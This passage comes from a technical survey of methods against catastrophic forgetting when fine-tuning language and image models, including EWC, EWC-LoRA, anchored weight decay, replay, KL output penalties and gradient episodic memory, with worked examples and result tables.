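In the revised version of June 2025, Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of MMLU still needs a theoretical justification and that they compared EWC with no other method. The first version mentioned neither limitation. The missing comparison matters most for judging the Fisher values, because an equal pull on all weights might have preserved the English scores as well. The experiment shows that penalizing changes to all the weights of a 2-billion-weight model is feasible and can prevent much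 of the damage, at least on tests similar to the reference data.

### Applying EWC to LoRA

Many people fine-tune with LoRA to save memory. EWC can be applied to LoRA's two thin matrices, B and A, by computing a Fisher value for every entry and penalising changes in each matrix separately. Zheng and colleagues prove that the result generally differs from EWC on the full matrix, because the model's outputs depend on the product BA, and each entry of the product is a sum, (BA)_ij = Σ_k B_ik A_kj, that combines entries of both matrices.

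The smallest example has one weight, w = w₀ + ba. Suppose an earlier task set both b and a to 1, and the Fisher value of w is 10. By the chain rule, the Fisher value of b is 10a² and that of a is 10b², so both are 10. With λ = 1, the two ways of penalising a change give these results.

| New values | Change in w | Penalty on w | Separate penalties on b and a |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2, a = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |
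| b = 1.1, a = 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The first change leaves the model unchanged, yet the separate penalties for it are large. The second alters the model, but its separate penalties add up to less than half of what they should. To first order, w changes by a·Δb + b·Δa. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, 10ab·Δa·Δb, which the separate penalties omit.

Estimating the Fisher values before fine-tuning creates a further problem. LoRA normally starts with B at zero, so the correction is zero too. A small change in A then has no effect on the outputs, so every Fisher value for A is zero and the penalty does not restrain A. Penalties on the separate matrices are still used. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) applies both a plain and a Fisher-weighted penalty directly to the LoRA parameters of a model that finds suitable skills for AI agents.

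Zheng and colleagues instead penalise the product:

L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_ij · ((BA)_ij)².

F_ij is the Fisher value of an entry in the full matrix. It is easy to obtain because the original matrix W stays constant during training, so the gradient for the correction equals the gradient for the full weight. After each task, the method, called EWC-LoRA, adds BA to W, resets B and A, multiplies the stored Fisher values by 0.9 and adds those of the task just learned.

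BA is the difference between the new weights and the old ones, so the method doesn't need a second copy of the old weights. It does need a Fisher value for each entry of the full matrix, which uses up some of the memory LoRA saves. In the paper's image experiments, training used about 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 18 for plain LoRA, and took hardly any longer.

### What the CIFAR-100 results measure

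The main test used a vision transformer, an image model, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. The model learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, in ten tasks of ten classes each. Final accuracy is the average over all ten tasks at the end of training. Stability is 100% minus the average relative drop from each earlier task's best score. Plasticity compares the model's accuracy on each task just after learning it with the accuracy of a model trained only on that task.

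| Penalty | Final accuracy | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain LoRA) | 82.99 | 87.56 | 98.86 |
| Precomputed Fisher | 83.87 | 93.15 | 94.74 |
| Separate Fisher values for the two factors | 86.41 | 94.23 | 96.47 |
| Fisher values for the product (EWC-LoRA) | 87.91 | 94.45 | 97.99 |

The standard deviations of final accuracy over five runs were between 0.2 and 0.9 points. EWC-LoRA beat the separate penalties by 1.5 points, nearly all of which came from better plasticity. Both methods forgot similarly little, but the separate penalties hindered new learning, which agrees with the first row of the small example, where they resist a harmless change.

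The precomputed Fisher row is a poor guide to the method of Šliogeris and colleagues, although it seems the closest to what they did. Zheng and colleagues estimated these values on the CIFAR-100 tasks themselves, before the model had learned any of them, and then kept the values fixed. The penalty therefore protected weights that mattered for future tasks, at a point where the loss on those tasks was not yet at a minimum, so low plasticity is to be expected. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to directions associated with the frozen weights, but this does not fit their own proof that Fisher values for the full matrix and for the correction are identical. The timing of the estimate and the data used for it are a simpler explanation.

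They also tried giving every weight the same fixed importance, which reached a final accuracy of 83.02. Precomputed Fisher values added only 0.85 points, a gain similar in size to the one Li and colleagues found when they weighted L2-SP by F. The larger gains in the table came from updating the Fisher values after each task.

None of these numbers measures how well the model kept what it learned in pre-training. The stored Fisher values start at zero unless the user supplies a prior, so the first task can change the pre-trained weights without any penalty. From the second task on, the penalty protects the earlier fine-tuning tasks, and it protects a pre-trained ability only if that ability happens to depend on the same weights. EWC-LoRA therefore addresses horizontal forgetting. To protect a chat model's general knowledge, a user would first have to supply Fisher values for that knowledge.

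Within that scope, the method beat plain LoRA by 3.7 to 19.9 points on four image collections, using the same λ of 10⁷ for all of them. When Zheng and colleagues computed the exact Fisher on 500 examples, the best λ was 10⁵, and final accuracy was slightly higher, at 88.28. This agrees with van de Ven's finding that the best λ depends on how one computes F.

They also checked whether Fisher values go out of date as the weights move. They recomputed the values for early tasks after the model had learned later ones, and their overall size fluctuated around the original level. The stored total gradually became less similar to each early task's own values, although the ranking of the weights changed less. Part of that decline is unavoidable because the total also includes the other tasks' values. A fixed estimate of F therefore seems to be a tolerable simplification on sequences of ten or twenty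 similar tasks. This is only weak evidence about what happens when the weights move much further from pre-training.

### A return to the plain distance penalty

Some recent work has gone back to holding all weights equally, for a training method that moves them very differently from ordinary fine-tuning. Evolution strategies do without gradients. At each step the procedure makes N copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy and scores the copies on the new task. It then moves the weights towards the noise of the better copies and away from that of the worse ones:

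θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ r_n ε_n,

where ε_n is the noise in copy n, r_n is its standardised score and α is the step size. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* demonstrated that this works for fine-tuning all the weights of models with billions of them. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that the method progressively damaged earlier skills. The weights drifted about 1,000 times as far as under GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning.

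The formula explains much of this drift. If a weight has no influence on the new task, its noise is unrelated to the scores, but the weight still takes a random step at every update. After T steps, its typical distance from the start is α√(T/N). *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) used α = 0.0005, N = 30 and T = 500, which gives a distance of about 0.002. This is tiny for one weight, but all 3 billion weights move this way at the same time.

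Their remedy, anchored weight decay, adds one operation after each step. Its quadratic form subtracts αλ(θ − θ₀) from the weights, where θ₀ is their original values. This is the L2-SP penalty applied directly to the weights. With λ = 10, every weight loses 0.5% of its distance from the start at each step, so the effect of old noise fades. For a pure random walk, the drift should level off at the distance produced by about 100 unrestrained steps, which is a bit less than half the distance after 500 such steps. The measured distance did level off, close to that of a run with 128 copies per step, which had also moved about half as far as the run with 30.

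Two models of 3 billion weights, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, were trained on 200 examples of one of two tasks. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in ProofWriter it draws logical conclusions. Six other tests, including GSM8K and a harder version of MMLU, measured the models' prior abilities. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

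| Model and new task | New task, no penalty | Prior abilities, no penalty | New task, with penalty | Prior abilities, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Countdown | +45.3 | −5.2 | +43.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen, ProofWriter | +35.6 | −1.3 | +34.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama, Countdown | +46.9 | −4.4 | +44.6 | −0.7 |
| Llama, ProofWriter | +30.5 | −3.9 | +29.3 | −0.8 |

The penalty lowered new-task scores by 1.2 to 2.3 points and reduced the average loss of prior abilities in all four cases. Schweighofer and colleagues chose λ on the first case and did not tune it for the others. A variant that penalises absolute instead of squared distances did about as well on Qwen's Countdown runs, with +44.3 on the new task and −0.9 on prior abilities. The runs varied a lot, though, and the figure of −5.2 has a standard deviation of 4.7. Prior abilities also rose and fell during training. In one Countdown run, accuracy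 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, dropped by 8 points over 300 steps and recovered by the end, so a measurement at the last step depends partly on when training stops.

A plain distance penalty suits this situation unusually well because it lets the weights move far only where the new loss is strongly curved. In directions that don't affect the new task, the loss has no curvature, so the weights return to their starting values. This removes the useless drift and keeps most of the useful drift. Ordinary fine-tuning has much less useless drift to remove, because the gradient in those directions is already close to zero. It does damage mainly through changes that help the new task, as in the two-weight example, where the distance penalty did no better than stopping early. The success of anchored weight decay is therefore weak evidence for using the same penalty in SFT.

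Schweighofer and colleagues left out Fisher values because a language model has countless possible uses, and they had no particular old task on which to estimate importance. They add that Fisher values could improve the method for someone with specific tasks in mind. They did not test whether the method preserves safety behaviour.

Using more copies per step is an alternative to the penalty. With 128 copies, Qwen gained 48.6 points on Countdown and lost only 0.6 on prior abilities. Both results are better than those of any penalised run with 30 copies, but each step requires about four times as many evaluations. GRPO gained 46.9 points on the same task with no average loss on prior abilities. But when Qwen learned ProofWriter with GRPO, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.1 points, although the size of the drop varied greatly between runs.

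The comparison with GRPO also shows that the distance the weights move is a poor measure of forgetting for comparing different training methods. Even with the penalty, the weights moved more than ten times as far as under GRPO, yet the output probabilities on prior tasks changed by a similar amount under both methods. The change in the model's outputs on old tasks is a more direct measure of forgetting. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* likewise found that large weight changes need not cause catastrophic forgetting, and that a small subset of the larger changes accounted for the gains on the new task.

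## Replay and output penalties

Replay and output penalties act directly on a model's outputs, using examples that represent its prior abilities, whereas weight penalties protect those outputs only indirectly.

These methods can train the model to match either the correct answers to the examples or the original model's outputs, including its mistakes. Users must also choose the inputs, which can be stored old data, a substitute such as public web text, text that the original model generated, or the inputs of the new task. Papers often change both choices at once, so it can be hard to tell which one affected the results.

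| Inputs | Correct answers held fixed | Original model's outputs held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored old data | Plain replay | Dark experience replay |
| Public text | Ordinary training on that text | Output penalty on that text |
| Text generated by the original model | Ordinary training on that text | Output penalty on that text |
| Inputs of the new task | (Fine-tuning itself) | Learning without forgetting |

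Plain replay minimises

L_new(θ) + λ · average over (x, y) in M of −log p_θ(y | x),

where M is the reference data, x an input, y its correct answer and p_θ the probability under the current weights. For running text, y is the next token. An output penalty replaces the added term:

L_new(θ) + λ · average over x in M of KL(p₀(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x)).

Here p₀ is the original model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

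In the earlier example with weights a and b, plain replay with λ = 1 ends at the same point as EWC as long as the old loss is quadratic. With the extra term b⁴ in the old loss, EWC still stops at b = 0.909, where that term equals 0.68. Replay includes the term in its loss, so it stops at b ≈ 0.49, where the term is about 0.06, but b's contribution to the new loss rises from 0.004 to 0.13.

For small changes in the weights, the KL divergence used as an output penalty is about ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀF(θ − θ₀), where F is the full Fisher matrix for the chosen inputs. The penalty therefore behaves like EWC without the diagonal approximation. It also stays accurate when the weights move far from θ₀, but it protects only the abilities that the chosen inputs cover.

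### Learning without forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, designed their method for image classifiers whose original training data are no longer available. Before training, they run the original network on every image of the new task and record the probabilities it gives to the old classes. They then add output units for the new classes, train those units alone for a while, and finally train all the weights on the new labels plus

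−λ Σ p₀′(i | x) log p_θ′(i | x),

where i runs over the old classes. The primes mean that each probability is raised to the power ½ and the results rescaled to sum to 1, which gives small probabilities more influence. Apart from a constant, this term is the KL divergence between the adjusted distributions. Li and Hoiem tried other measures of distance and found that the choice made little difference.

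The experiments tested the method on AlexNet, an early image network, pre-trained on ImageNet or Places365. Joint training, which also uses the old images and labels, shows what was achievable with that data. The table gives accuracy on the old task.

| Old task and new task | Original | Fine-tuning | Learning without forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then everyday objects | 57.0 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 56.9 |
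| Places365, then bird species | 51.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet, then handwritten digits | 57.1 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

When the tasks were similar, the new images were an adequate substitute for the old ones, but the digit images were too different to serve that purpose. Joint training with the digits lost almost nothing, so the network had room for both tasks, and the damage came from having no suitable old images.

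Li and Hoiem also compared their method, learning without forgetting, with a plain distance penalty on the weights, at several strengths. On two pairs of tasks, their method gave better combinations of old and new accuracy. They suggest that many small weight changes, each adding little to the distance penalty, can together change the outputs a lot.

The classifier had separate outputs for old and new classes, so it could label a photograph with a bird species and still give its old ImageNet probabilities for the same picture. A language model uses the same outputs for old and new tasks, so an output penalty on the new task's inputs resists the changes that fine-tuning is meant to make.

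### Dark experience replay

In dark experience replay (DER), which Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, the network keeps a small memory of old images. With each image it stores the network's output scores z instead of the correct label. Writing h_θ(x) for the current scores, the loss is

L_new(θ) + α · average over (x, z) in M of ‖z − h_θ(x)‖².

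Buzzega and colleagues compare raw output scores (logits) because turning them into probabilities discards some information. Under mild assumptions, matching the scores is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities. A variant called DER++ adds the plain replay term, so the model is trained to match both its old outputs and the correct answers.

The method fills its memory by reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being stored. It needs no boundaries between tasks, but it records some scores before the network has learned the task properly. The correct labels in DER++ help compensate for these poor scores.

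In one test, a network learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 two at a time and then had to choose among all ten. Final accuracy depended on the size of the memory.

| Stored images | Plain replay | DER | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44.8 | 61.9 | 64.9 |
| 500 | 57.7 | 70.5 | 72.7 |
| 5,120 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.2 |

Training on all classes together reached 92.2% accuracy. Learning without forgetting and a version of EWC both scored below 20%, no better than training without protection. DER's lead over plain replay shrank from 17 points to about one as the memory grew, probably because ten scores contain more information about an image than one label does, which matters most when few images are stored. With 200 stored images, the lead also nearly vanished (91.4% against 91.2%) when the network was given the pair of classes to choose from.

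These networks started from random weights, so the experiment measures forgetting between new tasks, not the loss of pre-trained abilities. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model once leaves only the original model to imitate, so DER reduces to an output penalty on stored examples. A later section covers its use for safety behaviour.

### Why whole distributions give a less noisy signal

For a single next token, the KL divergence from p to q is

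KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose the original model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is then about 0.085.

The penalty depends on the order of p and q. If the original model comes first, the penalty is greatest when the fine-tuned model assigns low probability to tokens that the original assigned high probability. If the fine-tuned model comes first, the penalty is greatest when it assigns high probability to tokens that the original assigned low probability.

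The KL divergence between distributions over whole texts is a sum over every possible text, so researchers estimate it from samples. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compare two estimates that use texts drawn from p. The simple estimate adds up log(p/q) for the sampled tokens, and it can be negative even though a true KL divergence cannot. Their alternative sums over the whole vocabulary at each position, using probabilities the models have already computed. They prove that both estimates are correct on average and that the alternative never has the higher variance.

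The same difference affects training. Suppose the original model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and fine-tuning has not yet changed this. The gradient of the KL penalty is zero, so the penalty does not change the model. If we instead sample an answer from the original model and train on it as if it were correct, the gradient with respect to the "yes" score minus the "no" score is −0.1 when the sample is "yes" and +0.9 when it is "no". These gradients average to zero over many samples, but each one pushes the model away from probabilities that already matched the original model's.

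On text sampled from the original model, the gradients of ordinary training and of a KL penalty, KL(original ‖ fine-tuned), point in the same direction on average, but the KL penalty's gradient is less noisy. On any other text, ordinary training makes the model predict that text better, whereas the KL penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

### How much pre-training data is enough

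Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much old data plain replay needs when the original data are available. They pre-trained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on public web text. They then fine-tuned each on twelve kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails and computer code, with 300,000 to 30 million tokens of new text. Pre-training text made up 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5% of the training mix. For each of the 1,500 runs they took the model at the point where its loss on held-out new text was lowest, and fitted this law:

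L_pt = L⁰_pt + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E.

L⁰_pt and L_pt are the losses on pre-training text before and after fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct new tokens, N is the number of weights, and p is the share of pre-training text in the mix. The other constants depend on the kind of new text. Forgetting grows with D because a model with more new data trains for longer before it overfits. Forgetting shrinks as N grows, and in the formula, replay has the same effect as multiplying N by 1 + Bp.

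| New text | B | Size multiplier at p = 1% | Resulting cut in the middle term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 287 | 3.9 | 2.0-fold |
| arXiv papers | 544 | 6.4 | 4.0-fold |
| Mathematics exercises | 9,135 | 92 | 28-fold |

Replay helped most when the fine-tuning text was least like the pre-training text. For the smallest model fine-tuned on 30 million tokens of arXiv papers, the fitted law gives a rise in pre-training loss of 0.68 without replay and 0.22 with 1% replay. For the largest model, the rise is 0.11 without replay and 0.07 with it. About 0.06 of that remaining rise comes from the term E, which replay does not reduce. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to their constant learning rate in fine-tuning, which undoes some of the benefit of the very low rates at the end of pre-training.

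The law's average error was 0.49% of the total loss. If that loss is about 3, the error is about 0.015. This is small compared with how much the small models forgot, but not compared with the effect of replay on the largest. When fitted only to models with up to 334 million weights and up to 3 million new tokens, the law predicted the pre-training loss of larger models on larger data sets with an average error of 0.83%.

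A 1% share can be very little text. One run used about 600,000 tokens of pre-training data before it reached its best point. However, when Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of pre-training data and fine-tuned on a large data set, the model saw the same pre-training tokens many times, overfitted them, and forgot more. They also measured forgetting only as loss on the kind of text they replayed, so the result does not establish that replaying 1% of general web text would preserve behavior such as a chat model's refusals.

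Replay barely hurt performance on the new task in these runs, and when new data were scarce it sometimes lowered the loss on held-out new text. To study this effect, Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pre-trained models of 150 million weights and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of code, mathematics or instructions, keeping the total training steps constant. Without replay, a model would have needed from 1.09 (code) to 1.87 times as much new data to match the best run with replay.

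Replay had a similar benefit in Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion weights, using public data in place of the unreleased original pre-training data. It raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and 2% on questions in Basque. In the small models, the benefit largely disappeared when pre-training had already included most of the new data. Protecting old abilities therefore need not hinder new learning, at least when the new data are few and unfamiliar.

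### Public text as a stand-in

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether public web text could replace missing pre-training data. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five tasks, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, with only 1,000 training examples per task. For each example, they added zero, one, three or seven passages from OpenWebText and trained on these with the ordinary next-token loss. Some runs also had a KL penalty of weight β.

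They measured prior abilities as average accuracy on six benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and a programming test. They measured performance on the new tasks with BERTScore, which rates an answer's similarity to a reference answer on a scale up to 100. The table shows averages over model sizes, tasks and seven runs per setting.

| Web passages per new example | β | Loss of prior ability | Gain on new tasks |
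|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Web text alone reduced forgetting by a factor of about three. Adding the weak KL penalty reduced it by a factor of more than seven with three passages per example, and the models still learned the new tasks as well as before. Seven passages brought no further improvement. One passage per example doubles the computation, and three quadruple it.

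The KL term in these runs is easy to mistake for a penalty on the web text. As Riemer and colleagues write it, it covers the inputs of the new task and has the fine-tuned model first:

KL(p_θ(· | x) ‖ p₀(· | x)), with x from the new task.

They do not specify whether the combined runs also apply the output penalty to the web passages. If those runs do, the last few rows combine three kinds of protection instead of two, the third being an output penalty on public text. In the rows without web text, the penalty can only have used new-task inputs, as in learning without forgetting. There, β = 0.001 almost halved the forgetting without hurting performance on the new tasks. At β = 0.1 forgetting stopped altogether, but the gain on the new tasks fell to 0.7. We can expect this conflict when the penalty and the new loss apply to the same output probabilities.

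The penalty needs little extra memory with LoRA because the frozen original weights are already loaded. Running the model without the trained correction gives the original model's probabilities.

The improvement is large partly because the unprotected models forgot so much. Riemer and colleagues chose the learning rate and LoRA settings in preliminary runs on the 3-billion-weight model and used them for every size. Without protection, the 14-billion-weight model lost 20.9 points and ended slightly below where the 1.5-billion-weight model had been before fine-tuning. Bethune and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models forgot less. The difference could be partly due to a learning rate that didn't suit the larger models, and gentler training might have avoided some of the forgetting without any replay. The new-task scores were also already about 81 before fine-tuning and rose only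 slightly, so "equal learning" is a rather coarse judgement.

*GeRe* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests a much smaller fixed set of text over a longer sequence of tasks. The researchers took 1,000 passages, without selecting them, from SlimPajama, a public imitation of Llama's training data. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on fifteen tasks in a row, mostly text classification, and mixed the same passages into the training data for each. They stored no examples from earlier tasks.

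| Protection, all weights trained | MMLU at the end | Average over the 15 tasks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 37.5 |
| Plain replay | 50.5 | 39.3 |
| Plain replay and KL penalty | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| Plain replay and penalty on internal values | 60.8 | 74.5 |

The original model scored 66.5 on MMLU, and training on all fifteen tasks at once gave an average score of 81.0 on those tasks. So plain replay recovered less than half of the lost general knowledge and hardly helped with the earlier tasks.

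The penalty in the last row applies to the last layer of internal values, which the model uses to compute its output scores. Zhang and colleagues calculate each value's mean and standard deviation over the 1,000 passages. At every token, they classify the value as high or low if it is more than one standard deviation above or below its mean, and as middling otherwise. The penalty applies only if fine-tuning moves a value out of its original class.

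In their experiments, preserving internal values seemed to work better than preserving output probabilities, but the comparison was uneven because they tried three weights for the penalty on internal values and only one for the KL penalty. When they multiplied the weight of a simpler penalty, on the squared change in internal values, by 100, the MMLU score rose from 55.0 to 60.7, so a stronger KL penalty might have done better too. The differences were much smaller with LoRA, where final MMLU scores were 55.8 without protection, 58.7 with plain replay, 61.0 with the KL penalty and 65.3 with the penalty on internal values.

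Repetition may explain why plain replay did so poorly when all weights were trained. The model went through each task fifteen times, so it saw each passage about 225 times. Zhang and colleagues observed that plain replay reached a low loss on the passages while its MMLU score stayed low. This looks like the overfitting that Bethune and colleagues found when they limited the supply of old text.

### Text generated by the model itself

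A language model can also generate its own reference data. In the four-task experiment with digits described earlier, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before each new task and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks, rather than storing old ones. This differs from on-policy training on the new task, which a later section covers, because the text comes from the model as it was before the new training.

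They then pre-trained a model of 205 million weights on educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. A KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether they applied it to real pre-training text or text the model had generated. Ordinary training on the same texts was only slightly worse. LoRA without replay learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

In the models the researchers trained themselves, every text began with a marker identifying its source, and generation started from that marker. The marker therefore always indicated which kind of text to produce or predict. This made old and new text easier to keep apart than in most published models.

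In the experiment closest to practice, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. A chat model normally responds to a user, but nobody has a list of questions that would cover everything it learned in pre-training, so they gave the model only the marker that begins a text. It then wrote passages much like pre-training data, such as the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and Python code. Because Llama's training data are unreleased, they substituted text from the public training data of another model, OLMo 3.

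| Reference data | Ordinary next-token training | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Public text from OLMo 3 | More forgetting than with no replay | Almost no forgetting |
| Text generated by the model | Less effective than the KL penalty | Almost no forgetting |

Both columns of the first row used the same public text, so the difference comes from what the loss held fixed. Marek and colleagues suggest that ordinary training forced the model to learn a second new distribution, that of the OLMo data, on top of Verilog. The KL penalty used the text only to compare the two models' outputs, so the text's exact source mattered less.

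This result conflicts with that of Riemer and colleagues, who reduced forgetting threefold by ordinary training on public text. Their runs were short, with 1,000 new examples, and the damage without replay was severe, so even an imperfect substitute could help. The Verilog runs were longer and gave the model more time to adapt to the OLMo text. This explanation is tentative because the studies also differ in models, replay text and benchmarks. A KL penalty on public text avoids the problem in either case.

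The two groups also disagree about generated text. Riemer and colleagues could not get enough variety from it to make a meaningful difference. They do not describe their prompts in detail, but Marek and colleagues started from an empty text, which may be what provides the variety.

In the Verilog experiment, "almost no forgetting" refers to average accuracy on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Joshi and colleagues found that such tests miss most of the damage to abilities that involve writing. The Verilog experiment did not measure refusals or instruction following, and generated text that resembles web pages might contain few examples of either.

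### Limited capacity and high learning rates

Replay cannot help if a model lacks the capacity to store both old and new material. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight. To see what happens near the limit, they pre-trained two models of 6 million weights each on mostly English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty on generated text. The model pre-trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing English. The model pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by losing some English, and the strength of the penalty determined the balance between the two.

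Further runs varied pre-training length and model size separately. With a weak penalty, every model reached a set target for Spanish, but forgetting was severe. With a strong penalty, the small and heavily trained models forgot less but failed to reach the target even after 100 passes through the data. Among models with the same pre-training loss, larger ones forgot less.

Some published models were trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so the limit could matter in practice, especially for small models. But most of the models in these experiments had 46 million weights or fewer, and only the Llama model had more than a billion. Marek and colleagues also inferred spare capacity from model size and pre-training loss instead of measuring how much information a model had stored. Capacity was not the main constraint in most of their runs, because a KL penalty on pre-training text reduced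 forgetting far more than a larger model did.

Replay also makes fast training less harmful. Marek and colleagues again used models of 6 million weights, and fine-tuned them on Spanish until each run reached the same loss. Without replay, lower learning rates reduced forgetting, but the benefit eventually levelled off, and at low rates halving the rate doubled the number of steps. When they mixed English text into every batch, the models could train at a high learning rate and reach the target loss much sooner, with little forgetting. Plain next-token training on the English text was enough to achieve this.

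Zhang and colleagues did not get the same protection from plain replay in their much larger model. When they raised the learning rate threefold in full fine-tuning, or tenfold with LoRA, MMLU fell to nearly 25%, the score expected from guessing, with or without replay. Only their penalty on internal values kept the score fairly stable. Marek and colleagues drew their English text from the full pre-training distribution, whereas Zhang and colleagues repeated the same 1,000 passages, so a high learning rate may be safe only with a larger supply of reference text.

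## Gradient episodic memory: correcting updates that would raise the old loss

Penalties and replay add a term to the training loss, and someone has to choose its weight. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) trains on the new loss alone. Before each update, it checks whether the step would raise the loss on stored old examples and, if so, changes the step's direction just enough to prevent the rise.

### From a limit on losses to a condition on gradients

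Suppose a model has learned t − 1 tasks, and M_k is a small set of stored examples from task k. Together these sets form the episodic memory. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato state the aim for task t as

minimise L_new(θ) subject to L(θ, M_k) ≤ L(θ_old, M_k) for every k < t,

where θ_old is the weights before task t began. The loss on an old task may fall but not rise. An output penalty, by contrast, resists any change from the old outputs, including an improvement. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also decided against adding the memory loss to the training loss, as plain replay does, because they expected the model to overfit the few stored examples.

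Two simplifications make the problem manageable. First, if no single step raises an old loss, that loss can never exceed its starting level, so it is enough to check each step, without keeping a copy of the old model. Second, the gradients can be used to estimate how a small step changes the loss. Let g be the gradient of the new loss, g_k the gradient of the loss on M_k, and η the learning rate. The ordinary update, −ηg, changes the loss on M_k by about −η(g · g_k), so the old loss rises when g · g_k is negative, meaning the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart.

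If g · g_k ≥ 0 for every old task, GEM uses g unchanged. Otherwise it looks for the closest vector g̃ that meets all the conditions:

minimise ½‖g̃ − g‖² subject to g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every k < t.

This is a quadratic program with one unknown per weight, or 1,109,240 unknowns for the image network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained on CIFAR-100. They solve the dual problem instead, which has one unknown per old task. Each condition gets a multiplier v_k ≥ 0, and the Lagrangian is

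½‖g̃ − g‖² − Σ v_k (g̃ · g_k).

Setting its derivative with respect to g̃ to zero gives g̃ = g + Σ v_k g_k. Substituting this back leaves

minimise ½‖g + Σ v_k g_k‖² subject to v_k ≥ 0.

With twenty tasks there are at most 19 unknowns. (The original paper puts a minus sign in front of the old gradients, which would reverse the conditions. This appears to be a slip.)

Plain replay adds the old gradient to every update with a fixed weight λ. In the formula for g̃, GEM instead adds it with weight v_k, which is zero when there is no conflict and otherwise just large enough to cancel the predicted increase in the old loss.

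### A-GEM: one averaged condition

GEM needs a separate gradient for every old task at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replace them with a single gradient g_ref, computed on a random batch from the whole memory. With only one condition, the quadratic program has a closed-form solution. If g · g_ref is negative, the update uses

g̃ = g − [(g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref)] g_ref.

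For example, let g = (3, 1) and g_ref = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −2 and the squared length of g_ref is 2, so g̃ = (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted changes are as follows.

| Gradient used | Change in new loss | Change in old loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), uncorrected | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| (2, 2), corrected | −0.8 | 0 |

The correction costs a fifth of the progress on the new task.

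Averaging can hide harm to a single task. Suppose two old tasks have gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 0), and the new gradient is (1, 1). The average old gradient is (0.5, 0), which doesn't conflict with the new one, so A-GEM leaves the update unchanged and the second task's loss rises. GEM would use (0, 1), which protects both tasks but doesn't lower their average loss.

Chaudhry and colleagues compared the methods on 17 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each, with a single pass through the data. Average final accuracy was 62.3% with A-GEM, 61.2% with GEM and 42.9% without protection, while training on all tasks together reached 68.3%. The worst forgetting of any task was 5 points with GEM and 15 with A-GEM on the stored images, compared with 14 and 15 points on test images. GEM's stricter guarantee held fairly well for the images in memory but hardly extended to new ones.

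Training took 5,238 seconds with GEM, 449 with A-GEM and 105 without protection. The paper describes A-GEM as about 100 times faster than GEM, but it was only about 12 times faster here and about 7 times faster on a sequence of digit tasks. A-GEM is faster partly because it makes fewer corrections, whereas GEM had to correct almost every update as the number of tasks grew.

Fine-tuning a pre-trained model once usually involves only one old task, in which case GEM and A-GEM use the same formula, except that GEM computes g_ref from the whole memory and A-GEM computes it from a random batch. Rongali, Jagannatha and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Domain-Tuning for Pretrained Language Models*, used this one-condition formula to adapt BERT-type models to medical text, with mixed results that a later section covers.

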